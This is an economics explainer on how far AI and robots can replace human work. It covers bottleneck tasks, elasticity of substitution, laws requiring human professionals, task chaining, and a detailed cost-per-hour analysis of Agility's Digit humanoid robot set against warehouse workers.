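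Trammell and Imas differ partly over which work counts. Many of Trammell's examples are performers, whose share of spending has stayed tiny through centuries of growth. Imas counts teachers, nurses and waiters, whose sectors are already large. Trammell's evidence is better for performers than for these workers, because recorded music and film have competed with performers for a century. Nobody yet knows how much of the spending on nurses would remain if robots could nurse equally well, because people have never had that choice.

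### Whether more computing power can replace the human touch

In Restrepo's model, people keep some tasks because compute is scarce, but he doubts that the human touch is a barrier to automation. He asks readers to imagine an AI therapist that performs as well as the best human ones, is available at any hour, never tires and knows the patient perfectly. He also imagines an AI that uses vast amounts of compute to diagnose and treat illness, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from it because it lacked "the human touch". In his view, enough compute can make up for that lack. His model therefore assumes that replacing the human touch takes extra compute, which may make a task not worth automating but never makes it technically infeasible to automate.

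Medical diagnosis is the best case for the view that people will accept a machine, because patients mostly want the right answer. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to choose between imaginary visits in which an AI examined a photograph of their rash. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. Having a clinician present raised the likelihood by 18.4 points.

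A large enough improvement in the AI outweighed the clinician's absence, but the result depends on where the improvement starts. An AI as good as a general practitioner already gained 19.1 points, so going from there to better than a specialist added only about 13, less than the clinician did. Some of the clinician's appeal may also have come from having someone to catch the AI's mistakes, and this would matter less with a more reliable AI.

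Patients facing surgery favoured the doctor more strongly. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, they preferred hearing about their operation from a human doctor with less accurate information to using an AI alone with better information. Both studies asked about hypothetical choices, which can differ greatly from what people do, as Abel and Johnson's readers show. In practice, the alternative to the machine is often no appointment at all. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared an AI tool that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a specialist. A technician operates it, and it can reach patients who have trouble getting to a specialist.

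Restrepo's argument fails for sport. In *Discussion*, a reply to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that compute could hardly replace athletes, because spectators value human struggle and achievement. Chess programs already play far better than any person, but people spend more in total to watch humans play than to watch programs. More compute improves the programs' moves, but better moves are not what the audience lacks. Thompson and colleagues add that this exception may not slow growth, since an economy can expand without automating athletes.

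Therapy falls somewhere between diagnosis and chess. ChatGPT's replies already score higher than those of strangers, but most people still choose the stranger. A low price or a few good experiences with ChatGPT might be enough to eliminate that majority.

### Work that the law reserves for people

The law can require a person even when neither the buyer nor the seller cares who does the work. Licensing rules allow only qualified people to do certain tasks, such as prescribing many medicines. Signature rules require a named person to approve a document, as an engineer does with the drawings for a bridge. Review rules let a machine do the work but require a person to check it. Liability has a similar effect without an explicit ban on automation. A law firm could let software draft a contract unaided, but the firm would have to pay for any mistakes, so it or its insurer may insist that a lawyer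 read the draft.

In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect immediately. It allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, so an AI therapist like the one Restrepo describes would be illegal there even if many patients wanted it. Professionals may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but they may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations or make treatment decisions by itself.

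Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred health insurers from using software alone to refuse, delay or cut back treatment as medically unnecessary. A licensed doctor or other qualified health professional must make that decision.

The Illinois law reserves the conversation for humans, and that takes up most of a therapist's working day. Under the Californian law, a human has to make the decision, but software can do much of the reading that comes before it, so an insurer might comply with far fewer doctors than it once needed. A legal requirement for a human signature is therefore a poor guide to how many hours of human work will remain.

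Governments can also loosen these rules. In 2018 the FDA authorised the first AI system to diagnose diabetic eye disease on its own. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed a general restriction on important decisions made wholly by computer, though people can still ask for a human to review the result. Rules that exist because machines make too many mistakes will be harder to defend as the machines improve. Rules meant to hold somebody responsible for a decision are more likely to last, because software can't be fined or lose its licence.

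Preferences can change too, and Wenger and colleagues mention evidence that good experiences with AI make people less reluctant to take its advice. But a government can't repeal a preference the way Illinois could repeal its therapy law in one legislative session. Audiences still watch human chess players 29 years after a computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match.

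## When a few unautomated tasks limit everything else

Some tasks are likely to stay with people for years, because machines do them badly, buyers want a person or the law requires one. Even if these tasks are a small part of all work, they can limit how much the whole economy produces. The limit is weaker when people can easily use more of what machines produce instead. A restaurant that gets ten times as many tables but keeps its one cook will serve hardly any more dinners, while a family with ten times as much rice and no more pasta can eat rice.

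### An economy with two tasks

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one per cent. It is close to zero for a restaurant's tables and cooks, and high for rice and pasta.

Imagine an economy with two equally important tasks. Machines do a quantity *M* of one, and people do a quantity *H* of the other. The standard formula for total output, the constant-elasticity production function, is

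*Y* = (½*M*ʳ + ½*H*ʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

If σ is 0.5, then *r* is −1 and output is 2*MH*/(*M* + *H*), the harmonic mean of *M* and *H*. The same formula gives the average speed of a journey from the speeds over its two halves, if the halves are equal in length. If a traveller who usually covers both halves at the same speed crossed one instantly, the average speed would only double, because the other half would still take the usual time.

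The table starts with one unit of each task. The machines then do more units while people still do one. Each unit of a task is assumed to earn what one more unit of that task would add to output.

| Machine task (*M*) | Output, σ = 0.5 | Income to the human task | Output, σ = 2 | Income to the human task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 67% | 1.46 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 4.33 | 24% |
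| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 30.25 | 9% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 100% | Unlimited | 0% |

With the low elasticity, unlimited machine work only doubles output. Nearly all income goes to the people doing the other task, because machine work is so plentiful that more of it is worth almost nothing. With an elasticity of 2, output can grow without limit and the owners of the machines receive nearly all the income. With an elasticity of exactly 1, output can also grow without limit, but half of the income still goes to each task.

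The human quantity, *H*, can grow. If people were split evenly between the two tasks, those whose task is automated can move to the other one, which doubles *H* and raises the ceiling from 2 to 4. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, lets workers move instantly by default, but notes that slow movement tightens the bottleneck. Retraining a typist as an electrician takes years, so the lower ceiling is the better guide to the short run.

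### Jones's weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the tasks that hold back output "weak links". He has remarked that a desktop machine now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

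Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, setting σ at 0.3. Nobody can directly measure the elasticity between all the tasks in an economy, so they rely on studies of how easily firms swap labour for capital, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits because some of that swapping happens when firms automate more tasks. The income share of computers also suggests that σ is low. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. In the two-task economy, the income share of the plentiful task shrinks only if σ is below one.

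If a group of tasks that now earns a share *s* of income became unlimited, total output would grow by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))ᵏ, where *k* = σ/(1 − σ). In the two-task economy, *s* is a half and *k* is 1, so output doubles, as in the table. Software earns about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent if σ were 0.5 and by less than 1 per cent if it were 0.3.

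Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI takes over all the thinking work that people could do remotely on a computer, and that this work accounts for a third of GDP. Unlimited amounts of it would raise GDP by about 18 per cent if σ is 0.3 and by 50 per cent if σ is 0.5, and would more than triple GDP if σ is 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists know only roughly.

The 18 per cent gain also excludes any work the displaced office workers do next. They earned half of all wages in this example. If they also made up half the workforce, moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same production function would give a gain of nearly 50 per cent, which is still small for an economy with unlimited free thinking.

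The two economists estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. They also estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. By their estimate, if firms had bought the improving machines but given them no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) by 2023 would not have happened.

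The 87 per cent figure is sensitive to its assumptions. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT judged, the machines' yearly advantage would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1. Changing σ to 0.1 lowers the 87 per cent to 57, and changing it to 0.5 raises it to 134, meaning productivity would have fallen without further automation. The evidence for any particular percentage is much weaker than the evidence for the general claim that growth came from giving machines more tasks.

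In the March 2026 version of their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti project that economic growth will rise from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes mathematically infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If about 3 per cent of tasks stay human for good, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they put at 0.5 per cent a year.

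Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the gap between economists and the heads of AI companies largely to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. Timing also matters, because a weak link limits growth only for as long as people have to do it. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (July 2026) discussed a version of the forecasts in which the fastest scenario reached 13 per cent growth by 2040. The blogger expected at least 30 per cent, because machines would take over the remaining tasks sooner than Jones was willing to imagine.

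### Restrepo's argument that machines eventually do all bottleneck work

In Restrepo's 2025 model of an economy with artificial general intelligence, machines eventually do at least some of every essential, or "bottleneck", task. For output to grow without limit, the quantity of a bottleneck task or the value of one more unit of it must also grow without limit, whereas both can stay bounded for a supplementary task.

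In the two-task economy, the human task is a bottleneck when σ is 0.5, because output can never exceed twice *H*. It is also a bottleneck by this definition when σ is 2, because although output grows without limit while people do the same one unit of work, the value of a second unit keeps rising too. A supplementary task is more like an optional extra. For example, suppose total output is everything the machines make, plus a bonus equal to the harmonic mean of *M* and *H*. However much the machines make, one more unit of human work never adds more than two units of output.

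Restrepo assumes that machines will eventually be able to do every task with a finite amount of compute, and that the economy's compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing without bound. He estimates that the world's computers can now perform about 10²¹ operations a second, compared with 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain, and cites a long-run estimate as high as 10⁵⁴. For physical work, he assumes that computers can control the necessary machinery, and he counts energy together with compute.

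In the two-task economy with σ at 0.5, suppose people do one unit of their task. One unit of compute does one unit of the machine task, but doing the human task by machine takes a hundred times as much. One more unit of the human task is then worth (*M*/*H*)² times as much as one more unit of the machine task. With 5 units of compute that ratio is 25, so compute adds more to output when it is used on the machine task. The ratio reaches 100 at 10 units of compute, and beyond that point automating some of the human task raises output.

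With 1,000 units of compute, the best plan is for machines to do 100 units of the machine task and nine units of the human task, in addition to the one unit that people provide. Output is then about 18. If machines did none of the human task, output would be only about 2. Machines could do the human task all along, but automating it only became worthwhile when compute was plentiful.

The general proof works the same way. If only people did some bottleneck task, its quantity could not grow much, because the number of people is limited. As the economy grew, the task's price would rise without limit while the compute needed to do it stayed finite, so a machine would eventually be cheaper. People may still do bottleneck tasks alongside machines after that, but the number of people would no longer limit output.

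The argument doesn't apply to supplementary tasks, because their price has a ceiling. If an optional extra is never worth more than two units of output and a machine needs three units of compute to provide it, people keep that task permanently. Restrepo also concludes that labour's share of income then falls toward zero, though wages stay positive.

Both premises can be challenged. Thompson and colleagues, who discussed his paper, point out that the model assumes that doubling labour and compute doubles output. Rare earth minerals, land and other scarce inputs may not grow with either. If the economy needs a fixed stock of some mineral as badly as it needs the human task in the example, output reaches a ceiling even after machines do all human work. For growth to continue, machines would have to find substitutes for the mineral too.

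They also doubt that compute will grow without limit. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–18, although the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown, improving language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But algorithms also have theoretical limits, and firms may stop adding compute if automating the remaining tasks costs more than paying people. Compute would then stop growing before the last bottleneck task was automated.

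Restrepo's result, on the other hand, only requires that machines can do enough tasks for output to grow without limit, not every task. Thompson and colleagues' point about athletes therefore holds more widely.

Even if Restrepo is right about where automation leads, the last tasks could take very long to automate. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which machines learn tasks from data. When that economy does move toward full automation, each halving of the share of tasks that people do takes longer than the one before. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, how long automation takes depends on how fast compute grows.

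### When one bad step spoils the whole job

Tasks can also limit each other within a single job. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his theory, the quality of each step multiplies the quality of the others, so a burnt sauce spoils a meal even if the ingredients are perfect. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between several tasks, some of which a machine could take over.

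Suppose someone makes a training video by writing the script, filming, editing and recording the sound. She has eight hours, the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and the value of the video is the product of the four qualities. If she spends two hours on each task, the value is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If software then does the editing at the same quality, she can spend two hours and forty minutes on each of the other three tasks, and the value rises to about 38.

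The software could even be much worse at editing than she was, because her extra time on the other three tasks would make up for any editing quality above 0.84, which is less than half her own. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, calls this the focus effect. Because she now produces more value per day, employers who compete for her have reason to pay her more. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, the usual scores of a job's exposure to AI overstate job losses, because those scores add up the tasks one by one.

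The effect has limits even before machines take over every task. It depends on quality continuing to rise in proportion to time, but a sound recording that gets eight hours of work instead of two is unlikely to be four times as good. Firms may also employ fewer workers even if each one is paid more, depending on how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper or better.

Automating the last task ends these gains. If software does three of the tasks at a quality of 2 and she spends all eight hours on the fourth, the value is 64. Automating the fourth task too would cut the value to 16 but save the firm her entire salary, so the firm would gain only if the lost value were worth less than her pay. Software that did the fourth task better would shrink that loss and could make it worthwhile to eliminate the whole job. Imas gives the example of a firm that has to spend $10 million to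 automate one task. The investment is much more attractive if that is the only task still needing a worker than if nineteen others remain.

For this reason, he worries more about jobs with few tasks than about jobs with high exposure scores. Roughly 3 million Americans are truck drivers, and a long-haul driver's work is mostly driving, because other people often handle the loading and logistics. A management consultant may have seven or eight linked tasks, and AI could do several of them and leave the consultant with a better-paid job.

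### Why machines take over neighbouring tasks together

Tasks can also depend on each other because work passes from one to the next. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies a sequence of steps in which a person has to check AI's work before using it. If AI does several neighbouring steps, the person checks only the final result, so the firm pays for one check instead of one for each step.

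One worked example has three steps, with time units that can be read as minutes. A person needs 25 minutes for step A, 6 for step B and 8 for step C. AI succeeds on 95, 30 and 90 per cent of its attempts at these steps, and a person has to check every attempt, which takes 25 minutes for A, 3.5 for B and 4 for C. If each step is assigned separately, the fastest plan is for the person to do A and B and for AI to do C, which takes 35.4 minutes of the person's time on average. If AI does all three steps and the person checks only the result of C, an attempt succeeds about a quarter of the time. Getting a correct result then takes about 3.9 attempts on average, each with a 4-minute check, or 15.6 minutes in total.

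AI therefore takes over step B, even though a person does it far more cheaply, because handing it to a person would require another check. The saving depends on the final check taking little longer when it covers more steps. As with any retry, the check also has to catch the mistakes, and a new attempt needs a real chance of a different result. If AI always fails on some kinds of step B, a person will still have to do those.

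The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues consider four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the good and bad steps alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. When the two good steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes.

Data on how people use AI fit the theory. Demirer and colleagues combined the tasks in O\*NET with records of what people ask Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do, and also used a catalogue of business processes that lists steps in the order workers perform them. AI did runs of consecutive steps far more often than chance would predict. It was also more likely to do a given type of step in workflows where it did the steps on either side. However, a language model supplied the order of the O\*NET tasks. AI did only 4 per cent of the steps in the catalogue,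 so the evidence covers an early stage of adoption.

*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives another reason for automating related tasks together. Doing one task can make people better at another. For example, writing up an experiment helps a scientist plan the next one. If a machine could do only the writing, she might still do some of it for practice, and the firm would gain little. Automating all the related tasks is more worthwhile once machines can do most of them.

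People also lose time when they pass work to each other. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a university that pays a professor to wipe the board, though a cleaner would do it for less. Calling someone in during the lecture and explaining the task would cost more than the professor's time. AI can make jobs broader or narrower. If checking AI's work takes less skill than doing the work, one person can more easily take on a broader job. But AI can also write the notes that a colleague needs to take over, which makes it easier to divide work among specialists.

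### Why firms might reorganise around machines

People in a firm can fill gaps in each other's skills, though the cost of coordinating them helps explain why firms do not grow without limit. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model a firm of coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the opposite scores. The firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, the same formula as in the two-task economy. A coder or writer alone has a competence of 1.8, but a firm with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. It is harder for copies of a single AI model to fill each other's gaps because they all have the same ones.

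Larger teams can divide work more finely, but they also lose more information in hand-offs and spend more time in meetings. In the model, the best team size is six. Adding people who are poor at coding and writing but good at coordinating raises it to seven. A coordinator earns 0.70 working alone and 2.41 in such a team, almost entirely by making other people more productive.

Firms of AI agents might not face the same limit on size. Copies of one model can share all their notes and files, while people have to summarise what they know. If agents coordinated well enough, larger firms would always produce more per agent, and one huge firm could supply a whole market. That could displace workers very differently from the gradual automation of tasks inside existing firms.

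Imas and colleagues simulate two cases. In a firm that mixes people and AI, the number of human specialists falls smoothly from about 4.6 to zero as AI's task skills rise. The second case is a market where people and AI work in separate firms, and the simulation holds AI's task skills fixed and improves only its coordination. All twelve human specialists keep their jobs until better coordination makes AI-only firms cheaper, and then all twelve lose them at once, even though AI can't do any task it couldn't do before.

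AI agents are still poor at this kind of coordination. The paper cites a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks because of lost context, poor checking and agents working towards conflicting goals. In a September 2026 interview, Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to cooperation between agents, and most of the progress to single agents working for longer.

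## What an hour of robot work costs compared with an hour of human work

Even when a machine can do a task and the task fits in with the rest of the work, a firm has to compare the machine's cost with a person's. People usually compare the cost per hour, but the cost per acceptable result, such as a crate delivered undamaged to the right place, is a better measure because a machine or person that is cheap by the hour may get little done in that time.

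### The cost of an acceptable result

For a machine, the cost of each unit of output is

(*A* + *R*) / (*H* × *q*),

where *A* is the annualised capital cost, *R* is the yearly running cost, *H* is utilisation and *q* is throughput. For a person it is *w*/*p*, where *w* is the fully loaded labour cost per hour and *p* is the person's throughput.

The annualised capital cost is the yearly charge that repays the machine's price, including installation, with interest over its working life. For a price *P*, an interest rate *i* and a life of *n* years, the charge is *P* × *i* / (1 − (1 + *i*)⁻ⁿ), the same formula banks use for mortgage payments. A $100,000 machine that lasts five years costs $20,000 a year without interest and about $26,400 a year at 10 per cent interest. A firm that pays cash should count the interest too, since it could have used the money for something else.

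The yearly running cost covers software, maintenance, energy and supervision. Energy is often the smallest. A robot that draws one kilowatt costs 15 cents an hour to power if electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Supervision is easy to overlook, but if one attendant looks after ten robots, every hour of robot work includes six minutes of human work at the human price.

Utilisation counts only the hours when the robot does useful work, so it leaves out charging, repairs and waiting for the next pallet. Throughput counts only acceptable output. A crate put on the wrong shelf doesn't count, and the time someone spends moving it counts as supervision. Breaks, paid holidays and slack periods also raise the cost of an hour of actual human work. A comparison that includes the worker's idle time but assumes the robot never waits is biased towards the robot.

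Setting the two costs equal gives the break-even hours, (*A* + *R*) / (*w* × *q*/*p*). Suppose a machine costs $60,000 a year and a worker costs $30 an hour. To pay for itself, the machine has to replace 2,000 hours of human work a year, which takes it 2,000 hours if it works as fast as the person and 4,000 if it works half as fast.

A machine can take much longer to break even if the supervision it needs grows with the hours it runs. If the half-speed machine also takes up a quarter of an attendant's time, each hour it works saves a net quarter of an hour of labour instead of half an hour. Break-even doubles to 8,000 hours, nearly all of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the machine takes up half of an attendant's time, it uses as much labour as it saves and never pays for itself.

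### Agility's figures for Digit

The American company Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that moves plastic crates called totes in warehouses and factories. In September 2026 it filed an S-4, a disclosure document that American companies submit for a merger. The merger went through, and Agility's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 5 November, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). The filing's figures are unusually detailed, because most of Agility's American rivals are private and don't publish their accounts.

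Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, reports that a customer who buys the next model, Digit v5, pays about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over the five-year life that Agility assumes, the total is $400,000. According to Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), Agility compares the robot with a worker whose fully loaded cost is $30.50 an hour. In 2025 Agility booked the sale of five robots to one of its own investors at a similar price, $210,000 each.

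Without interest, the robot and its deployment cost $44,000 a year, and the yearly fee brings the total to $80,000. One full-time shift is about 2,000 hours a year, so on that schedule an hour of Digit's work costs $40, against $30.50 for the person. If the two work equally fast, the robot breaks even at about 2,620 hours a year ($80,000 divided by $30.50), so the person is cheaper on one shift and the robot is cheaper on two. If Digit works half as fast, break-even rises to about 5,250 hours a year, or 101 hours every week.

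Interest at 10 per cent raises the annual capital charge from $44,000 to $58,000 and the break-even point to about 3,080 hours. That rate isn't high for a new kind of machine with no second-hand market. Sankar, who writes for a venture capital firm, assumes a lender would charge Agility 12 per cent on a loan to build its robots.

Agility expects the worker's cost to rise by 5 per cent a year. Averaged over five years and ignoring interest, that lowers break-even to about 2,370 hours a year. A robot that lasted only three years would need nearly 3,600 hours a year. Agility took a $2.8 million write-down in 2025 on equipment that consists mostly of robots placed with customers, and Sankar suspects that older models were leaving service before their five years were up. According to *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the German consultancy Roland Berger, advanced robotic hands last less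 than a year in heavy use.

The hourly cost of a human worker is also open to question. The median American who moves goods by hand earned about $18.38 an hour in May 2025, and Sankar puts the full cost at $24 to $28 once benefits or a staffing agency's charges are added. Digit needs about 3,080 hours to break even against a worker who costs $26 an hour, or about 3,620 hours with interest included.

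Agility has told investors that a customer would recover the initial capital cost in about 1.1 years. Huxiu reconstructs this figure by assuming that Digit works 120 hours a week and that every hour replaces $30.50 of labour. Digit would then replace about $190,000 of labour in the first year, against a capital cost of $200,000. This leaves out the deployment fee and the $36,000 annual fee. With both included, the payback is about 1.4 years, which would still be an excellent investment. On one shift, Digit would replace only $61,000 of labour in the first year and cost $36,000 in fees, leaving $25,000 towards a bill of $220,000. It would wear out long before it paid for itself, even if the worker's cost rose by 5 per cent a year.

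### Whether a worker is only an operating cost

Hiring a worker has upfront costs for recruitment and training, which are left out of the claim that people stay cheaper because a worker is only an operating cost. Suppose a warehouse spends $4,000 recruiting and training one worker. That adds $1 to the cost of each hour she works if she stays for two years full-time, and $8 if she leaves after three months. The calculation is the same as for a robot, with her time at the firm in place of the machine's working life. Her employer also faces a risk that a robot's owner does not, because she can resign and take the training with her.

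Digit's purchase price alone, spread over five years of single shifts, adds $20 to each hour of its work. A worker also has a large capital cost, about eighteen years of food, housing and schooling, but her parents and the taxpayer paid it, so the employer pays only for her hours.

Agility also leases Digits for $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus about $25,000 for deployment. Over five years, leasing costs $535,000, compared with $400,000 for buying. The lease works out at $107,000 a year, so it breaks even at about 3,510 hours a year, or 68 hours a week. Leasing for the full five years is in effect borrowing the purchase price at more than 20 per cent a year.

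For that extra money, the customer can return the robot when the lease ends. Agility's one large order, for 1,000 robots, is on a three-year lease. Over three years, leasing costs $331,000 per robot, while buying costs $328,000 if the robot has no resale value afterwards. A firm that doubts it will need the robot in the fourth year therefore loses almost nothing by leasing. But it pays the $8,500 every month of the contract, whether the robot works three shifts or sits idle.

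An employer can adjust a person's hours much more freely than a robot's. Suppose a warehouse needs 500 extra hours of work before Christmas and none after it. A staffing agency adds 40 to 55 per cent to the wage, according to Sankar, so at the median wage the warehouse would pay roughly $26 to $28 an hour and nothing in January. Buying a Digit robot for those 500 hours would cost $160 an hour.

A supervisor can also reassign people quickly, for example by asking someone who moves totes to sweep up a spill, count stock or show a visitor round. A robot can switch only to tasks that somebody has already prepared it for.

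If demand falls, a firm with workers loses notice pay, perhaps severance, and what it spent on training, while a firm with robots loses whatever part of its investment it has not yet recovered. Suppose a warehouse has 3,000 hours of work a year for a Digit robot, well above break-even without interest. The robot saves $55,500 a year after fees, so over five years it repays its $220,000 and gains the firm another $57,500. If the warehouse loses its main customer after two years and cannot resell the robot, it loses $109,000. A one-in-three chance of this happening wipes out almost all of the expected gain. The popular claim that workers are less of a financial risk for an employer is therefore right. That advantage matters most where demand is uncertain or seasonal, and very little in a warehouse that runs day and night.

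### Whether a robot can work 120 hours a week

Agility's headline savings depend on Digit working 120 hours a week, or 20 hours a day for six days. On that schedule, Digit works 6,240 hours a year and costs about $13 an hour to buy and run. Even if interest were 10 per cent and Digit worked at half a person's speed, its cost would almost exactly match $30.50 an hour.

The hardware may be able to work 120 hours a week. Agility's new model, presented in September 2026, recharges in nine minutes and can work among staff without safety barriers, according to Loupia (2026) in *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde*. But a warehouse also needs that much suitable work each week. Many close at night, and a site that runs two shifts in December may run only one in February. *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), by the market-research vendor New Market Pitch, lists a South Carolina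 factory owned by the German parts maker Schaeffler as one of only two publicly verified sites where Digit does sustained work. Digit has worked eight-hour daily shifts there since early 2025.

Customers have no experience yet with the schedule that Agility assumes. By the company's own count, Digits had worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites by September 2026 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Two robots working 120-hour weeks would reach that total in about five years. Crowe also notes Agility's warning that its figures rest on many assumptions and that actual prices and utilisation could differ.

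The logistics company GXO has several years' experience with the Digit robot and plans to bring it to two more American sites in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). A customer's plan to expand is stronger evidence than a projection, though GXO may be buying experience with a new technology as well as cheap labour. Its robots at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, had moved more than 100,000 totes by October 2026. That is a modest total, because at one tote a minute 100,000 totes would take about 1,700 hours, less than a year's full-time work for one person.

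### How fast humanoids work

All of Agility's comparisons assume that Digit gets as much done in an hour as a person. According to Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, the company has not published how many totes Digit moves in an hour and agrees throughput targets separately with each customer. Evidence about speed therefore has to come from other robots.

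In January 2026 the British company Humanoid tested its wheeled HMND 01 robot for two weeks at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot moved 60 totes an hour, according to the blog Live in the Future. That met the trial's target, but one tote a minute would be a leisurely pace for a person moving light totes a short distance.

In February 2026, BMW published longer records for Figure 02, one of Figure's humanoids, which loaded sheet-metal parts at the carmaker's plant in South Carolina. On ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, it loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours, or about 72 parts an hour. Figure's targets, which are not measured results, included an 84-second work cycle, more than 99 per cent of parts placed correctly and no human interventions in a shift. Neither company has published what the project cost or saved. A robot that kept to this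 shift pattern all year would work 2,600 hours, almost exactly Digit's break-even without interest.

The clearest comparison with people comes from a China Post sorting centre in Shenzhen, where humanoids from the Chinese company Robotera pick parcels from a heap and put them on a conveyor. Huxiu reports that the robots handled about 600 parcels an hour in the company's own tests, but about 100 in the sorting centre, with its poor light, reflections, soft bags and odd shapes. Engineers worked there from November 2025, collecting data and retraining the models by day and watching the robots at night. The robots handled about 900 parcels an hour by March 2026 and about 1,200 by the end of May. People there average just over 1,000, and the best reach about 1,200.

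So a humanoid can match skilled workers at one repetitive task, and the improvement took only half a year. If such a robot had Digit's yearly cost and replaced American workers at $30.50 an hour, it would have to work 26,000 hours a year to break even at a tenth of human speed, three times as many hours as a year contains. At 1.2 times human speed, it would need about 2,200. The customer or the supplier also has to pay for the engineers' six months, and nobody has published that cost. It may be small per robot if a hundred robots doing the same job can share what the first six learned, but it will not be if every new site needs its own half-year of engineering.

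Forecasters make very different assumptions about speed. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker (Minevich, 2026, *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*). In August 2025, Morgan Stanley's analysts assumed that one humanoid at $5 an hour could do the work of two people at $25 (OODAloop, *1 humanoid robot at $5/hour can do the work of 2 humans*). This fourfold difference in assumed speed would change the cost of each task by the same factor. JPMorgan's assumption is the better guide to 2026, because the International Federation of Robotics described humanoids in a June presentation as mostly trials and prototypes so far (IFR, 2026), and the Shenzhen robots are an unusually fast example doing a single task.

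### Why estimates run from $2 to over $50 an hour

Published costs for an hour of humanoid work range from $2 to more than $50. Most of that spread comes from what each estimate includes, and Digit's own figures can produce almost all of it:

| What the figure includes (Digit, September 2026 prices) | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Software and maintenance only, 120 hours a week | $6 |
| Plus purchase and deployment | $13 |
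| Plus interest at 10 per cent | $15 |
| Leased instead of bought, 120 hours a week | $17 |
| Bought without interest, 2,000 hours a year | $40 |
| Leased, 40 hours a week | $51 |
| Bought without interest, 2,000 hours a year, per hour of human work replaced at half speed | $80 |

The $2 figure is Roland Berger's projection for future robots. The consultancy projects that advanced humanoids will cost $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035 and about $2 an hour to operate. Its press release, *Labor for 2 dollars per hour* (2026), describes the figure as "running costs" that robots could reach in the future. According to Minevich, it covers energy, software, network connections and scheduled maintenance, but not the purchase or lease. Rojas also includes depreciation, which would spread the purchase price over the robot's working life, so the two accounts don't quite agree.

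Leaving out the purchase price makes a fairly small difference here. A $25,000 robot that lasts five years adds only 83 cents an hour at 6,000 hours a year, or $2.50 at 2,000. The bigger assumption is that robots will cost about an eighth of Digit's present price and be far cheaper to maintain. Digit's software and maintenance alone cost nearly $6 an hour at 120 hours a week, and $18 an hour on a single shift.

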